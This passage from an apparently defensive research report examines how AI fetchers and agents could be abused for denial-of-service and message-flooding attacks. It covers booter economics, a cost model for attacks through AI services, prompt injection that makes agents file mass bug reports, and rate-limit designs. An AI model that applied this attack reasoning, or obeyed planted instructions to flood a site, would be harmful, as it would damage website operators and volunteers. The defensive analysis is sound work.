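That figure overstates the disagreement. Two of the observatories were honeypot networks, which record reflected attacks. The other two were network telescopes, ranges of unused addresses that pick up stray replies when an attacker floods a target directly using random forged addresses. A target could appear in all four only if it suffered both kinds of attack on the same day. The two honeypot networks overlapped much more, each sharing more than half of its targets with the other. But all four observatories together recorded only 23% of the targets in a sample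 from the protection company Netscout, and 33% of those from its competitor Akamai.

The trends agree somewhat better than the totals. All five series on reflected attacks rose in 2020 and fell in 2021, but their weekly correlations were weak to moderate, from 0.17 to 0.59 where statistically significant (1 would be perfect agreement). A large swing that several observers record is therefore probably real, but a small change in one company's figures may be due only to a change in its customers.

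Hiesgen and colleagues also read 24 industry reports, most of them about 2022. Two reported a rise in reflected attacks and three reported a fall. No company clearly explained how it had identified attacks, and some picked out numbers that made the danger look greater. The companies publish these reports mainly to sell protection against attacks.

### Cloudflare's figures for 2026

Cloudflare (2026) said in its *DDoS Threat Report H1 2026* that attackers had shifted from botnet floods to reflection and amplification. It cited DNS-based attacks, which made up 34.3% of network-layer attacks (those aimed at connections and network equipment, not the software that serves web pages) in the first half of the year. But the 34.3% includes direct DNS floods as well as amplification. In a DNS flood, a botnet sends queries straight to the target's own DNS servers until they can't keep up, without using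 reflection or amplification. DNS floods alone rose from 25.7% of network-layer attacks in the first quarter to 40.0% in the second.

Attacks using CLDAP, a version of LDAP that runs over UDP, were the better evidence for a shift. Company networks use CLDAP to look up users and machines, and a server left open to the internet returns answers tens to hundreds of times as large as the request. CLDAP attacks rose 580% between the first and second quarters. Cloudflare (2026) found that in the third quarter they fell 99.5%, to 0.05% of network-layer attacks, while DNS amplification rose 215%, to 3.43%.

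These percentages seem to describe changes in share. Cloudflare reports a 122% increase in other UDP floods, and their share went from 14.06% to 31.31%, which is an increase of that size. If the same holds for the rest, the missing shares follow:

| Type of attack | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLDAP amplification | About 1.5% | About 10% | 0.05% |
| DNS amplification | Not given | About 1.1% | 3.43% |
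| DNS flood | 25.7% | 40.0% | Not given |
| Other UDP floods | Not given | 14.06% | 31.31% |

So DNS amplification was only a small part of the DNS total behind the announced shift. The two kinds of amplification together fell from about 11% of attacks in the second quarter to 3.5% in the third, even though one of them more than tripled. But amplification is still common. Cloudflare counted 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter, and 3.43% of that is about 620,000.

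Cloudflare doesn't explain why CLDAP attacks fell so sharply. A few attackers changing their methods might be enough to cause such a drop, since Nawrocki and colleagues attributed 59% of the DNS attacks they found at the exchange point in 2019 to a single group or person.

A flood of page requests from an AI service would not appear in any of these shares. If Cloudflare recognised the flood as an attack, it would count those requests among the 14.4 trillion HTTP attack requests it blocked in the third quarter. Cloudflare breaks that total down by the target's industry and country, but not by the kind of service that sent the requests.

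### How much AI traffic is normal?

A website owner needs to know how much AI traffic to expect in order to recognise an attack through an AI service, and the published figures vary with what people count. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, put automated systems at 57.5% of requests for web content in June 2026. SEOmator's *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (2026), using Cloudflare's public data, reports that bots made up 39.3% of all the requests Cloudflare served in October. The second figure includes requests for the images and scripts on each page, which a person's browser loads but many bots skip, and that probably accounts for much of the gap.

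Neither number is AI's share of traffic. Rynne Whitnah of IBM points out that the June figure also includes search engines and ordinary scrapers, which have long outnumbered people. AI bots other than Google's main crawler made 4.2% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025).

Most AI traffic comes from crawlers. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports that 52% of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network in June 2026 were for training AI models, up from 22% in spring 2025. User-triggered fetchers, which give an attacker more control, account for much less of the traffic. SEOmator puts them at 3.9% of AI crawling in October 2026. Fastly, a rival content delivery network, puts them at around 15% of AI traffic on its own network, according to TechRadar.

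Traffic from agents is growing fastest. Fortune (2026) reports that the security company HUMAN found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, or about eightyfold. It started from almost nothing, and *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) notes that agents were still a tiny percentage of the total in HUMAN's 2025 data.

In November 2026, OpenAI sent 12.0% of all bot traffic on Cloudflare's network, and 57.5% of OpenAI's requests came from ChatGPT agent, according to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026). ChatGPT agent therefore sent about 7% of all bot traffic on the network. Part of the increase in the agent's share may be because Cloudflare's data began listing it again in October.

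When agent traffic grows this fast, an alarm with a fixed threshold soon becomes useless. An eightyfold increase would have set off a site's alarm set at ten times the previous year's agent traffic, even without an attack.

Normal AI traffic can also overload a site. In 2025, Fastly recorded a fetcher that peaked at 39,000 requests per minute to a single site, with effects like those of an attack but no malicious intent (SiliconANGLE, 2025). That is 650 requests per second, comparable to the hundreds per second in the 2014 WordPress attack. Fastly's Simon Wistow told SecurityBrief Australia that for some sites the volume of AI bots is "indistinguishable from a DDoS attack".

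AI requests can strain a website's server more than the same number of human requests. In May 2026, 51% of AI requests on Fastly's network reached the website's server, compared with less than 9% of human requests, according to SecurityBrief UK (2026). Fastly's network answered the rest from stored copies. At those rates, 650 AI requests per second would send about 330 to the server, while 650 human requests would send fewer than 60. Wikimedia has the same problem with bots that request pages people rarely read.

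Smaller sites have also had trouble with crawlers. PPC Land (2026) reports that PatronView, a publisher, blocked Amazon's crawler in August 2026 after recording 117,000 page reads a day. That averages only 1.4 reads per second, so even a modest rate can be unwelcome if it is sustained.

Failed requests are a poor warning sign too. According to SEOmator, 23.1% of AI bots' requests on Cloudflare's network in November 2026 ended in errors such as "page not found" or "access denied". A burst of requests for pages that don't exist may come from an attacker or from a model that generated wrong addresses.

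### Forged crawler names

A website's log records the name that each visitor's software sends, and anyone can send a false one. Between July 28 and August 23, 2026, the security company GreyNoise recorded scanners that used the names of 13 AI crawlers from eight companies. The scanners were searching for passwords and access keys that careless administrators had left in public files (*Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials*). The name they sent for ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, matched the real one exactly.

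GreyNoise could tell the scanners from real crawlers in several ways:

- Six of the names arrived from the same 824 addresses in almost equal numbers, and the requests had the technical fingerprint of a single program.
- None of the addresses appeared in the lists that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Amazon publish for their crawlers.
- None of the traffic under the six names included a request for robots.txt. For the real ClaudeBot, that file was the most requested path, at 12% of its traffic, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* (2026).
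- The scanners also sent 263,849 batches of requests under the name Google-Extended. PPC Land explains that this is only a label for use in robots.txt files, and no real crawler has that name.

GreyNoise doesn't know who ran the scanners or whether they obtained any passwords. Fastly recorded more than 6 million requests of the same kind in a single day, according to its *AI Bot Cosplay*.

These attackers used the AI companies' names but not their machines, so this isn't amplification. However, a site owner who counts attacks by the name in the log would blame ChatGPT for traffic that OpenAI never sent. Few sites seem to check whether the name is genuine. The security company DataDome visited 698,214 websites under the forged name of an AI assistant, and 79.7% neither blocked nor challenged it, PPC Land reports.

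The target of an attack might also never suspect that an AI company's service was used, because some of these services fetch pages under the name of an ordinary browser. xAI's did so when Chen and colleagues tested it. PPC Land mentions a case in which one question to a chatbot led to 16 requests from 12 addresses, all disguised as human visitors.

Real AI traffic can also look like an attack. Honeypots run by the SANS Internet Storm Center received requests for URLs containing the text "%%target%%", which looks like a placeholder that software failed to fill in. Almost all of these requests came from OpenAI's IP addresses. Broken links could have caused them, and there is no evidence that anyone provoked them.

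Checking a visitor's IP address against the company's published list is more reliable than checking the name the visitor gives, and signed requests would be better still. But the lists change, and a site's copy can go out of date. Apple added 4,656 addresses to its crawler's list in one update in August 2026, and according to PPC Land, any site still using the old copy lacked two thirds of the addresses on the new list. Even a perfect check only proves that a request came from an AI company's machines, not who asked for it.

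### Who can observe what

To confirm an attack, somebody has to connect the harm at the target with the person who caused the requests, but no single party has all the information to do that.

| Observer | Can observe | Cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| The target | The time, address, stated name and requested page of each visit | Who asked the AI service to make the visit |
| The AI company | Accounts, prompts and the requests its own servers send | How much harm the requests did, or what other AI companies sent |
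| A content delivery network | Visits by many AI services to all its customers | Accounts and prompts |
| An internet provider or exchange point | Addresses and amounts of traffic | Individual pages and prompts, which encryption normally hides |

An AI company can count the requests its own servers send to a site, but it has less information when an agent works inside a user's browser. Those requests come from the user's internet connection, and the target can easily mistake them for a person's.

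An attacker who uses several AI services can keep the traffic from each one low. If five companies each send a small site 20 requests per second, they may each notice nothing unusual, but the site receives 100 requests per second. Only the site and its content delivery network can measure the total.

### What the lack of confirmed attacks means

Neither Flesch's test nor the planted instructions that Zscaler found amounted to an attack on an outside website.

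The lack of public reports is better evidence against large attacks than against small ones. If OpenAI's addresses had sent one website 10,000 requests per second for an hour, Cloudflare or Fastly would probably have noticed, since both study AI bots and publish what they find. A burst of 20 requests per second that takes a small shop offline for five minutes could easily go unreported.

Researchers built honeypots to find NTP attacks, but these missed about nine in ten of the attacks that the protection company recorded. AI services have no comparable honeypots, so we can infer very little about the number of small attacks from the number of reported cases.

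### A study that could find them

Decoy websites would probably catch few attacks by themselves. Decoy DNS servers work because attackers search for servers that can reflect traffic. Attackers choose their targets for other reasons, such as a grudge or a ransom, and a made-up business would give them little reason to attack. Decoy sites are more useful for measuring what AI services do when nobody is attacking. To find attacks, researchers would also need to monitor real websites, preferably small ones in industries that attackers already target. Cloudflare lists software, gambling and information technology among the main targets of short attacks.

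Such a study could run as follows:

1. Researchers set up 200 decoy sites and recruit 2,000 real ones. All of them record AI visits in the same format, and software checks each visitor's address against that day's published lists.
2. They flag any ten minutes in which one AI service sends a site at least 20 times its usual peak. Because the choice of threshold can change the count so much, they publish results for several thresholds and count targets as well as bursts.
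3. They send the AI companies a list of the flagged sites and times, mixed with an equal number of ordinary moments.
4. Each company looks up its own records and returns a few totals for each entry, such as how many accounts caused the requests, how many came from the busiest account, and whether the agents had all read the same page.
5. The companies also search their logs for bursts towards the participating sites that the researchers didn't flag.
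6. A separate team stages small attacks on its own websites, with the companies' permission, to find out how many the analysts detect.

Hiesgen and colleagues gave Netscout and Akamai a list of targets, and the companies compared it with their private records and returned the results. An AI company could do the same without handing over prompts or names.

The totals should distinguish most attacks from sudden popularity. When a news story spreads, thousands of accounts ask different questions about the same few pages. In a simple attack, a handful of accounts would request hundreds of different addresses on one site, or many users' agents would visit it after reading the same planted text. A careful attacker with thousands of accounts could imitate a crowd, so the researchers would have to label some cases only as suspected.

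Some decoys could imitate the AI service instead of the target. Researchers could run a small public chatbot or link-preview tool that accepts long lists of addresses, as the ChatGPT function did, but visits each site at most once. Anyone who submitted 500 addresses on one site would reveal the intended target without harming it. This is the closest equivalent to a DNS honeypot, and like one, it would miss attackers who use only other services, such as ChatGPT.

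The staged attacks matter most if the study finds no real ones. Suppose the analysts detect 60% of the staged attacks. Watching 2,000 sites for a year is then equivalent to watching 1,200 sites and detecting every attack. If real attacks are independent of one another and the analysts find none, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below 3 ÷ 1,200, or 2.5 attacks per thousand sites per year. (The 3 is used because when three events are expected on average, the chance of seeing none is about 5%.) This limit would apply only to similar sites and to attacks about as easy to detect as the staged ones.

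If the study does find attacks, the overlap between the two searches gives a rough estimate of how many both missed:

estimated attacks = attacks found from the sites' logs × attacks found from the companies' logs ÷ attacks found in both

For example, if the sites' logs show 30 attacks, the companies' logs show 40, and 20 appear in both, the estimate is 30 × 40 ÷ 20 = 60. The two searches found 50 distinct attacks, so both would have missed about ten. The honeypot researchers used a version of this method to get their estimate of 85% to 97%, which proved far too high. The method can't account for attacks that neither search could find, such as those through agents in users' own browsers, so the result should be treated as a minimum.

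## When would an attacker prefer an AI service to other means?

Nobody has confirmed an attack through an AI service, perhaps partly because attackers rarely need such a service. For $20 or $30 a month, a booter (an attack-for-hire service) will flood almost any address a customer enters. An AI service would have to be cheaper, safer or more effective, and for large floods it probably isn't. It is more likely to have an advantage in small attacks that use up a website's processor time or its staff's attention.

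### The booter business in 2015

*Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015) analysed the leaked databases of two booters, Asylum Stresser and Lizard Stresser, and data from the website of a third, called VDO in the paper. Customers paid a monthly fee, usually between $10 and $300. More expensive plans allowed longer attacks and more of them at once, but even cheap plans allowed unlimited consecutive attacks, so each attack cost very little.

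| Booter | Period | Paying customers | Revenue | Attacks | Revenue per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum Stresser | October 2011 to March 2013 | 3,963 | $35,382 | 483,373 | 7 cents |
| Lizard Stresser | December 2014 to January 2015 | 176 | $3,368 | 15,998 | 21 cents |
| VDO | December 2014 to February 2015 | 2,779 | About $52,800 | 138,010 | 38 cents |

Booters depended on easy payment. About 15% of Asylum's registered users and 23% of VDO's bought a subscription, and both sites took PayPal. Lizard Stresser took only Bitcoin, and fewer than 2% of its users paid, though its notoriety probably also attracted people who were just curious. After the researchers reported booters' accounts to PayPal and it began freezing them, the share of 23 monitored booters that could accept PayPal fell from 70–80% to a low of about 10%. Seven of the 23 shut down, and most of the others switched to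 alternatives such as Bitcoin.

The booters owned few of the machines that did the damage. They rented servers from hosting companies that let through traffic with forged sender addresses, and used them to trigger amplifiers belonging to other people. Different booters often used the same amplifiers. Of the servers that the researchers identified in attacks, 42% of the NTP servers and 35% of the DNS servers served more than one booter. Nearly 80% of the DNS servers were still open at the same address a month later, and more than 60% after 13 weeks, but half of the home and office devices that booters abused through SSDP were gone within a week.

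For *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues bought attacks on their own network from booters in 2018. One booter replaced around 30% of its NTP servers over two weeks, then switched to a new set from one day to the next. All the NTP attacks they compared used a total of 868 servers, out of about nine million potentially usable ones. A booter therefore loses almost nothing when one owner repairs a server.

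One study tested four booters, whose basic plans cost $8 to $20 a month and premium plans $89 to $250. The basic attacks averaged 1.4 gigabits per second. An attack from a $179 premium plan peaked at 20 gigabits per second, about a quarter of what the booter had promised. The shortfall would matter little to most customers, since Cloudflare considers 100 megabits per second enough to overwhelm a server or website.

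### Prices and structure now

The cheapest plans still cost about as much as they did then. *Assessing the Aftermath* puts unlimited monthly use at around $20. Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, reports prices from €25 to €19,999 at a booter with more than 550,000 users. (One booter's price list is thin evidence for a whole market.)

The way booters do business has changed more than their prices. Booters now take cryptocurrency and communicate with customers through Telegram channels. Some also sell attack capacity to smaller booters, whose websites forward orders to them automatically. After police seized dozens of booters in December 2022 and May 2023, ten of them accounted for 97% of the automated orders that still arrived at the seized addresses.

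### What takedowns achieved

In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues compared the number of attacks that honeypots recorded each week with the number they expected from the trend and the season. *Assessing the Aftermath* applied the same method to later police actions.

| Event | Change in recorded attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
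| Police seize the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No significant change | – |

Kopp and colleagues were more pessimistic about December 2018. At an internet exchange point, traffic towards one kind of reflector fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, but they found no significant fall in the number of systems under attack. Collier and colleagues suggest that Kopp's four months of data were too short to allow for seasonal effects. The two results may also conflict less than they seem to, because a honeypot, like Kopp's measure of traffic towards reflectors, records requests sent to reflectors and not the traffic that reaches a target.

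Many seized booters came back quickly. One that the FBI seized in December 2018 had a spare domain. Three days later, that domain was among the million most popular sites, and customers' old passwords still worked. Of the 48 booters that police seized in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 that police seized the following May came back too.

Some effects lasted longer than the dip in attacks. The other 23 booters seized in December 2022 never came back, and those that did attracted 80–90% fewer visits. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evidence based policing (of booters)* reports 75 booters 12 days after those seizures, down from 108. The 2018 action closed two of the three largest booters and left the third with about 60% of the market. But customers could evidently still find attacks to buy, since the number of attacks recovered each time.

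Warning advertisements worked surprisingly well while they ran. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency paid Google to show them to people in Britain who searched for booters. Attacks on British addresses stopped growing, while attacks on American ones continued to rise. Growth in Britain resumed soon after the campaign ended.

Operation PowerOFF, an international campaign against booters, combined both approaches in April 2026. The 21 participating countries sent warnings to more than 75,000 users, took down 53 domains, issued 25 search warrants and made four arrests, according to figures from the European police agency Europol quoted in Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that police also obtained databases with more than 3 million user accounts. The prevention work included search advertisements and the removal of more than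 100 addresses from search results, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026).

It is unclear whether this reduced attacks. Cloudflare recorded a peak in April and then a decline, and calls the operation a possible reason for the decline, but its totals include attacks unrelated to booters. The US Justice Department seized one of NightmareStresser's domains in 2022, but the booter, which is the one with the €25 plan, stayed in business until the department seized it in September. Alaska Native News' *FBI Seizes DDoS-for-Hire Domains as Part of Continuing District of Alaska Crackdown* (2026) describes NightmareStresser as one of the longest-running services of its kind.

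### How an AI service compares

The table applies to AI services with an unfixed flaw like the one in ChatGPT's lookup function. A service that opens only one page per message is much less useful to an attacker.

| | AI service with a flaw | Booter | Rented botnet | Open DNS servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Nothing, or the price of accounts | About $20–30 a month | A rental fee | A server that allows forged addresses, $35–500 a month in 2015 |
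| Capacity | Perhaps thousands of requests per message, never tested | 1–20 gigabits per second in 2018 tests | Enough to disrupt Twitter and Netflix in 2016 | About 30 times the attacker's own traffic |
| Forged addresses | Unnecessary | The booter takes care of them | Unnecessary | Necessary |
| Who could identify the attacker | The AI company | Police who obtain the booter's database | Police who catch the botnet's owner | The company that rents out the server |
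| Blocking | Easy if the company publishes its addresses | Protection companies can filter reflected packets | Hard, because the machines belong to ordinary people | Protection companies can filter the replies |
| Lifetime | Days, once the company acts | Years, with changes of domain | Until police or owners clean up the machines | Often months per server, with many replacements |

A booter is a cheap way to flood a connection. One basic plan in Kopp and colleagues' test cost $19.83 and delivered 2.2 million packets per second. A customer who used it for only one five-minute attack would pay about three cents per million packets. A web request usually makes the target do much more work than a packet does, so an AI service can cost more per request than a booter costs per packet and still be worth using against a website.

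#### The case for using one

The AI company pays for the computing, and a free service charges the attacker nothing. The attacker needs no special hosting and doesn't have to trust a criminal seller, which matters because booters often don't deliver what they sell. Light Blue Touchpaper listed 75 booters and suspected that perhaps half didn't work.

The strongest advantage is probably the AI company's reputation. A protection company can safely discard reflected DNS or NTP packets, but blocking an AI company's requests also blocks real users. An AI service could therefore reach a website that a cheap booter attack would not affect, although some booters also sell floods of web requests.

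#### The case against

An AI company that keeps logs can link the target's address to the account that submitted it. A service without accounts still receives the attacker's network address. Attackers can disguise that address, but booter customers rarely do. Only about 2% of the visits to seized booter sites came through public proxies or similar services, and none came through Tor, a network that hides users' addresses. For these customers, an AI service would be no safer than a booter, but it might not be much riskier either, since the April operation led to only four arrests.

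The AI company can also limit requests centrally or switch off the faulty function in a day. Concentrating amplifiers in fewer networks can shorten the time they stay useful to attackers. Memcached servers amplify far more than NTP servers, but Kopp and colleagues found booters' NTP attacks more reliable. They think this is because Memcached servers sit in fewer networks, which detect abuse sooner. An AI service is even more concentrated, because one company runs it. However, OpenAI ignored Flesch's reports for about a week, so a quiet attacker might have longer than a day.

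Finally, many booter customers want to attack something an AI service can't reach. VDO and the other two booters mostly hit home connections and gaming servers, for example to throw an opponent out of a game. A home connection normally has no web page to fetch, so a fetcher's request would get no answer and add almost no traffic. (Collier and colleagues also cite a study in which web servers were the main targets.)

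### A break-even calculation

Suppose that a small shop's website fails at 50 searches per second, and an attacker wants to keep it offline for ten minutes. That takes 50 × 600 = 30,000 requests. The calculation makes four further assumptions:

- The AI service requires an account, and the attacker can get accounts for 10 cents each.
- Each account can send 50 messages in the ten minutes.
- The service has no per-destination limit.
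- A booter could also take the site down, and charges $28.70 a month, which is NightmareStresser's €25.

The price of accounts and the number of messages are invented. The cost of one attack through the AI service is then:

cost = 30,000 ÷ (fan-out × 50) × $0.10

| Fan-out | Accounts | Cost of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | $60.00 |
| 10 | 60 | $6.00 |
| 100 | 6 | $0.60 |
| 5,000 | 1 | $0.10 |

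Someone who wants a single attack pays the booter $28.70, so the AI service is cheaper if its fan-out is above about two. But VDO's regular customers launched about 25 attacks a month on average, which brings the cost down to $1.15 per attack. The AI service then needs a fan-out of about 52 to match that price.

The result depends on the AI service having no per-destination limit. If the service sends each site at most five requests per second across all its users, the attacker can't reach 50 however much they spend. Without such a limit, the fan-out matters most because it varies so much. In Chen and colleagues' tests, OpenAI and Anthropic each made one request for a normal page, while Flesch thought 5,000 possible. If accounts cost a dollar instead of ten cents, the break-even points rise to about 20 and 520, still far below 5,000. If the service needs no account, the attack takes only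 time.

The attacker's time may be the larger expense. At $25 an hour, 20 hours spent looking for a flaw would cost $500, as much as 17 months of the booter's subscription, and the company might fix the flaw within days. Flesch needed only ten minutes, but others could search for weeks and find nothing.

A booter could spread that expense over its customers. Split among VDO's 2,779 subscribers, $500 comes to 18 cents each. Booters have used web reflectors before, as when Karami and colleagues saw some offer attacks through WordPress sites. If AI services ever become a regular means of attack, it may well be because a booter sells access to them. But thousands of customers using the same vulnerability would alert the AI company much sooner than one careful attacker would.

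### Costly queries and unwanted messages

The attack on the shop needs very little bandwidth. If each request is 500 bytes, 50 requests per second amount to only 0.2 megabits per second, a five-hundredth of the 100 megabits per second that Cloudflare considers enough to overwhelm a server. A defence that looks for high traffic volume would miss the attack, and each request looks like an ordinary search. A booter's reflected flood is much cruder, because it fills the connection and can't target the site's slowest page.

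Sending messages to people costs an attacker even less relative to the harm done. If an agent files one bug report for each message it receives, and the other assumptions stay the same, an attacker can use 40 accounts, at a total cost of $4, to have 2,000 reports filed and give a volunteer about four weeks of work. Agents need more computing than fetchers, so a free plan might allow only five reports per account, which would raise the cost to $40. The attacker may also need accounts on the website that receives the reports, but booters don't sell a comparable service.

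For this kind of harm, the main alternative to the AI service is a language model on the attacker's own computer. Anyone can download one, and it can write 2,000 different reports without leaving a record at an AI company. An attacker would choose the AI service mainly for what a private model lacks, such as a network address that websites trust. With indirect prompt injection, the attacker could also act through honest users' accounts, but wouldn't know when or how often those users' agents would act. The method therefore wouldn't suit someone who wants to win a game tonight, though it could still suit someone with a long grudge against a small organisation.

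Nobody has shown such a campaign against an outside target, so the preference for small harms is inferred from cost, not observed. It still affects which limits would help, because a cap of five requests per second would stop the attack on the shop but not 2,000 bug reports spread over a month.

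## Which technical limits stop a fetcher or agent from being used as an amplifier?

The most important limit is a cap on how much traffic an AI service sends to any one website, counted across all its users. Limits on each request or each account also help, but an attacker can get around them with more requests or more accounts. Agents need separate limits on messages and form submissions, because a few hundred emails can do harm even when sent too slowly to overload a server.

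### Limits for fetchers

To count its requests to a website, a fetcher first has to work out which website each address leads to. It can convert addresses to a standard spelling, which gives each site one name. This also lets it drop duplicates, such as addresses that differ only by capital letters in the site's name or "#top" at the end. Removing duplicates does little against a deliberate flood, because an attacker can invent thousands of page names or search terms. The fetcher can't treat those addresses as duplicates, since the website may return a different page for each.

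A redirect can lead to a different site, so the fetcher has to repeat its check at each one and count every request against the site it actually contacts. Pellegrino and colleagues also warn that anyone can point a domain name they own at any IP address. If a thousand names point to one machine, a limit per name lets the fetcher send that machine up to a thousand times the intended number of requests. A limit per IP address can be too strict, because one address at a content delivery network can serve thousands of unrelated sites. An operator could combine a low limit for each name with a higher one for each IP address.

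The next limit is a cap on the number of addresses in one request. After the ChatGPT flaw, Qrator suggested 10 or 20, which is enough for most honest users. A cap doesn't limit the total number of fetches, but it reduces how many each request can trigger, so an attacker has to send more requests and the operator has more chances to notice.

A shared cache lets the fetcher answer many users with one visit. If 1,000 people ask about the same news article, the service fetches it once and reuses the copy. Requests that arrive while the first fetch is running should wait for its result, or they will all find the cache empty and go to the website. Caching protects a website well when a page suddenly becomes popular, but poorly when an attacker requests a different address each time.

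### A shared budget for each website

A per-destination limit covers those different addresses too. Programmers often build such a limit as a token bucket. Each request uses up one token, the bucket refills at a fixed rate, and the fetcher delays or refuses requests while it is empty. If the bucket holds *B* tokens and gains *r* tokens per second, the most that can go out in *t* seconds is:

maximum requests = *B* + *r* × *t*

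Suppose an AI service gives each account a bucket of ten tokens that gains one token every ten seconds. One account can then send at most 10 + 0.1 × 600 = 70 requests in ten minutes, which is harmless, but an attacker with 1,000 accounts can send 70,000. Now suppose the service also gives each website a bucket of 20 tokens that gains five per second and is shared by all accounts.

| Limit | Accounts | Requests at once | Requests per second after that | Most in ten minutes |
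|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per account | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 70 |
| Per account | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 70,000 |
| Per account and per destination | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 3,020 |

The small shop in the break-even calculation fails at 50 searches per second. If the operator only limits each account, an attacker with 1,000 accounts can send the shop 10,000 requests at once and then keep it offline with 100 per second. The shared bucket caps the total at 25 requests in any second, however many accounts the attacker has. Halving the per-account limit instead would only double the number of accounts the attacker needs, and it would also halve the limit for every honest user.

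All of the operator's machines have to share one request limit for each website. If a hundred machines each keep their own count and each allow five requests per second, the website can receive 500 requests per second. The operator can send all requests for a given site through one machine, or divide that site's limit among the machines.

No single request budget suits every website. Five searches per second would be too many for a site that takes several seconds to answer one, so a fetcher also has to slow down when a site shows signs of overload. An overloaded server can return an error that means "too many requests" or "temporarily unavailable", sometimes with a Retry-After header that states how long to wait. Without that header, the fetcher can wait one second after the first failure, then two, four and eight, which makes five attempts in 15 seconds.

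This delay has to apply to the whole service, because if each user's request starts its own countdown, 1,000 users still cause 1,000 first attempts. A "page not found" error should not trigger the delay, because an attacker could then cut the service's users off from a healthy site by requesting pages that don't exist. Google's crawlers support Retry-After, and Google added the header to its guide on reducing crawl rates on October 6, 2026, according to Google's *Changelog*. The fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ignored a requested ten-second delay when Chen and colleagues tested them.

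#### Recommendations from 2016

Several of the eight recommendations by Pellegrino and colleagues also apply to AI services. A service that runs scripts in the pages it opens should limit how many requests those scripts can send. The researchers also recommend that services turn off decompression where possible, and otherwise cap the resources it can use. Services should accept calls only from scripts on websites they trust, so that an attacker can't chain several services together.

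They suggest that services counter probing by accepting only selected ports (55 of the 68 services accepted an address with a port number). A service can also take the same time to answer whether or not the page exists or, if that would make it too slow, limit the rate of requests. None of their eight recommendations caps what a service sends to one site across all its users, so a service could follow them all and still let 1,000 accounts flood a website.

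### Limits for agents

An agent can take many steps for one instruction, so any limit on its activity has to cover the whole task. A limit of ten sub-agents per agent still allows 1,110 sub-agents over three levels (10 + 100 + 1,000). It is safer to set a fixed number of page visits for the task, perhaps 100, shared by the lead agent and all its sub-agents. Retries should count towards that number. The software that sends the requests should enforce the limit, because a model may fail to follow an instruction to stop.

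Messages and forms need much lower limits over much longer periods than page visits do. Five per second is sensible for page visits but far too high for bug reports. Suppose an operator's agents share a bucket of five reports for each software project, refilled at five per day. Over 30 days, they can file at most 5 + 5 × 30 = 155 reports with any one project. At five minutes each, those reports would take a volunteer about 13 hours, compared with 167 hours for 2,000 reports.

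The operator also has to decide what counts as one destination. Thousands of projects receive bug reports through GitHub, so a single limit for the whole site would either block honest users or be too high to protect any one project. The limit has to apply to each person or project that receives messages. That is simple for an email address but harder for a web form, since the agent may not know who reads the submissions.

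User confirmation protects against planted instructions if the user reads the request and refuses. It doesn't stop a dishonest user, who will approve every step of their own attack. For unusually heavy use, such as a load test, an AI company could require proof that the user controls the target site before raising the limit for that site. Google already has a fetcher for this kind of check, Google Site Verifier, which looks for a code the owner has placed on the site.

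Finally, limits have to apply across sessions. If an agent may send ten emails per session, an attacker can open 50 sessions and send 500. The operator should keep running totals for each account and each recipient over days or weeks, even if the agent keeps no memory between sessions. These totals reveal something about what users do, but the operator can store counts without the text of the messages and delete them when the period ends.

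### Which limits the AI companies document

The comparison is uneven because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe different parts of their systems. The table uses OpenAI's overview of its crawlers, Anthropic's documentation for its web fetch tool, and Google's documentation for URL context, a tool that lets Gemini models read web pages. The row on robots.txt uses Google's general rules for user-triggered fetchers.

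| Limit | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses or fetches per request | Not mentioned | Optional, no default | 20 addresses |
| Reuse of stored copies | Its search and training crawlers may share the results of one crawl; not mentioned for ChatGPT-User | On by default, but the developer can bypass it | Tries Google's search index first |
| Robots.txt, when a user asks for a page | May not apply | Refuses blocked addresses | Generally ignored |
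| Limit per website across all users | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Developers can cap the number of fetches Anthropic's tool makes, but Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* states that there is "currently no default limit". The newer Chinese edition, *Web fetch 工具*, explains that the cap includes failed fetches and applies to one turn, meaning a user's message and everything the model does in response. Anthropic's hosted agents, called Managed Agents, don't support the cap. It can help an honest developer control a runaway agent, but a dishonest developer can leave it out. The tool can also return a "too many requests" error, so some rate limit exists, but the documentation doesn't state how high it is or whose requests it counts.

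Google sets its cap itself. Google's *URL context* allows 20 addresses per request and visits a page live only if the index has no copy. The guide for developers who use Firebase, Google's app platform, is also called *URL context*. It adds that the tool doesn't follow links inside a page and retrieves at most 34 megabytes from each address. A single request could thus make a site send up to 680 megabytes if it had 20 files of that size and the index held none of them. (The Firebase guide also states that the tool does not fetch live pages, which contradicts its own description of the live visit.)

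Google says it aims not to overwhelm servers with its crawlers, and site owners can ask for a lower crawl rate. Google publishes no equivalent figure for URL context. All three companies may have per-destination limits that they don't publish, since exact numbers would help an attacker stay just below the limits.

### A rule that prevents data theft

Anthropic's fetch tool can also open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in a user's message, a search result or the output of certain tools. The model therefore can't make up an address and visit it, which looks relevant to flooding.

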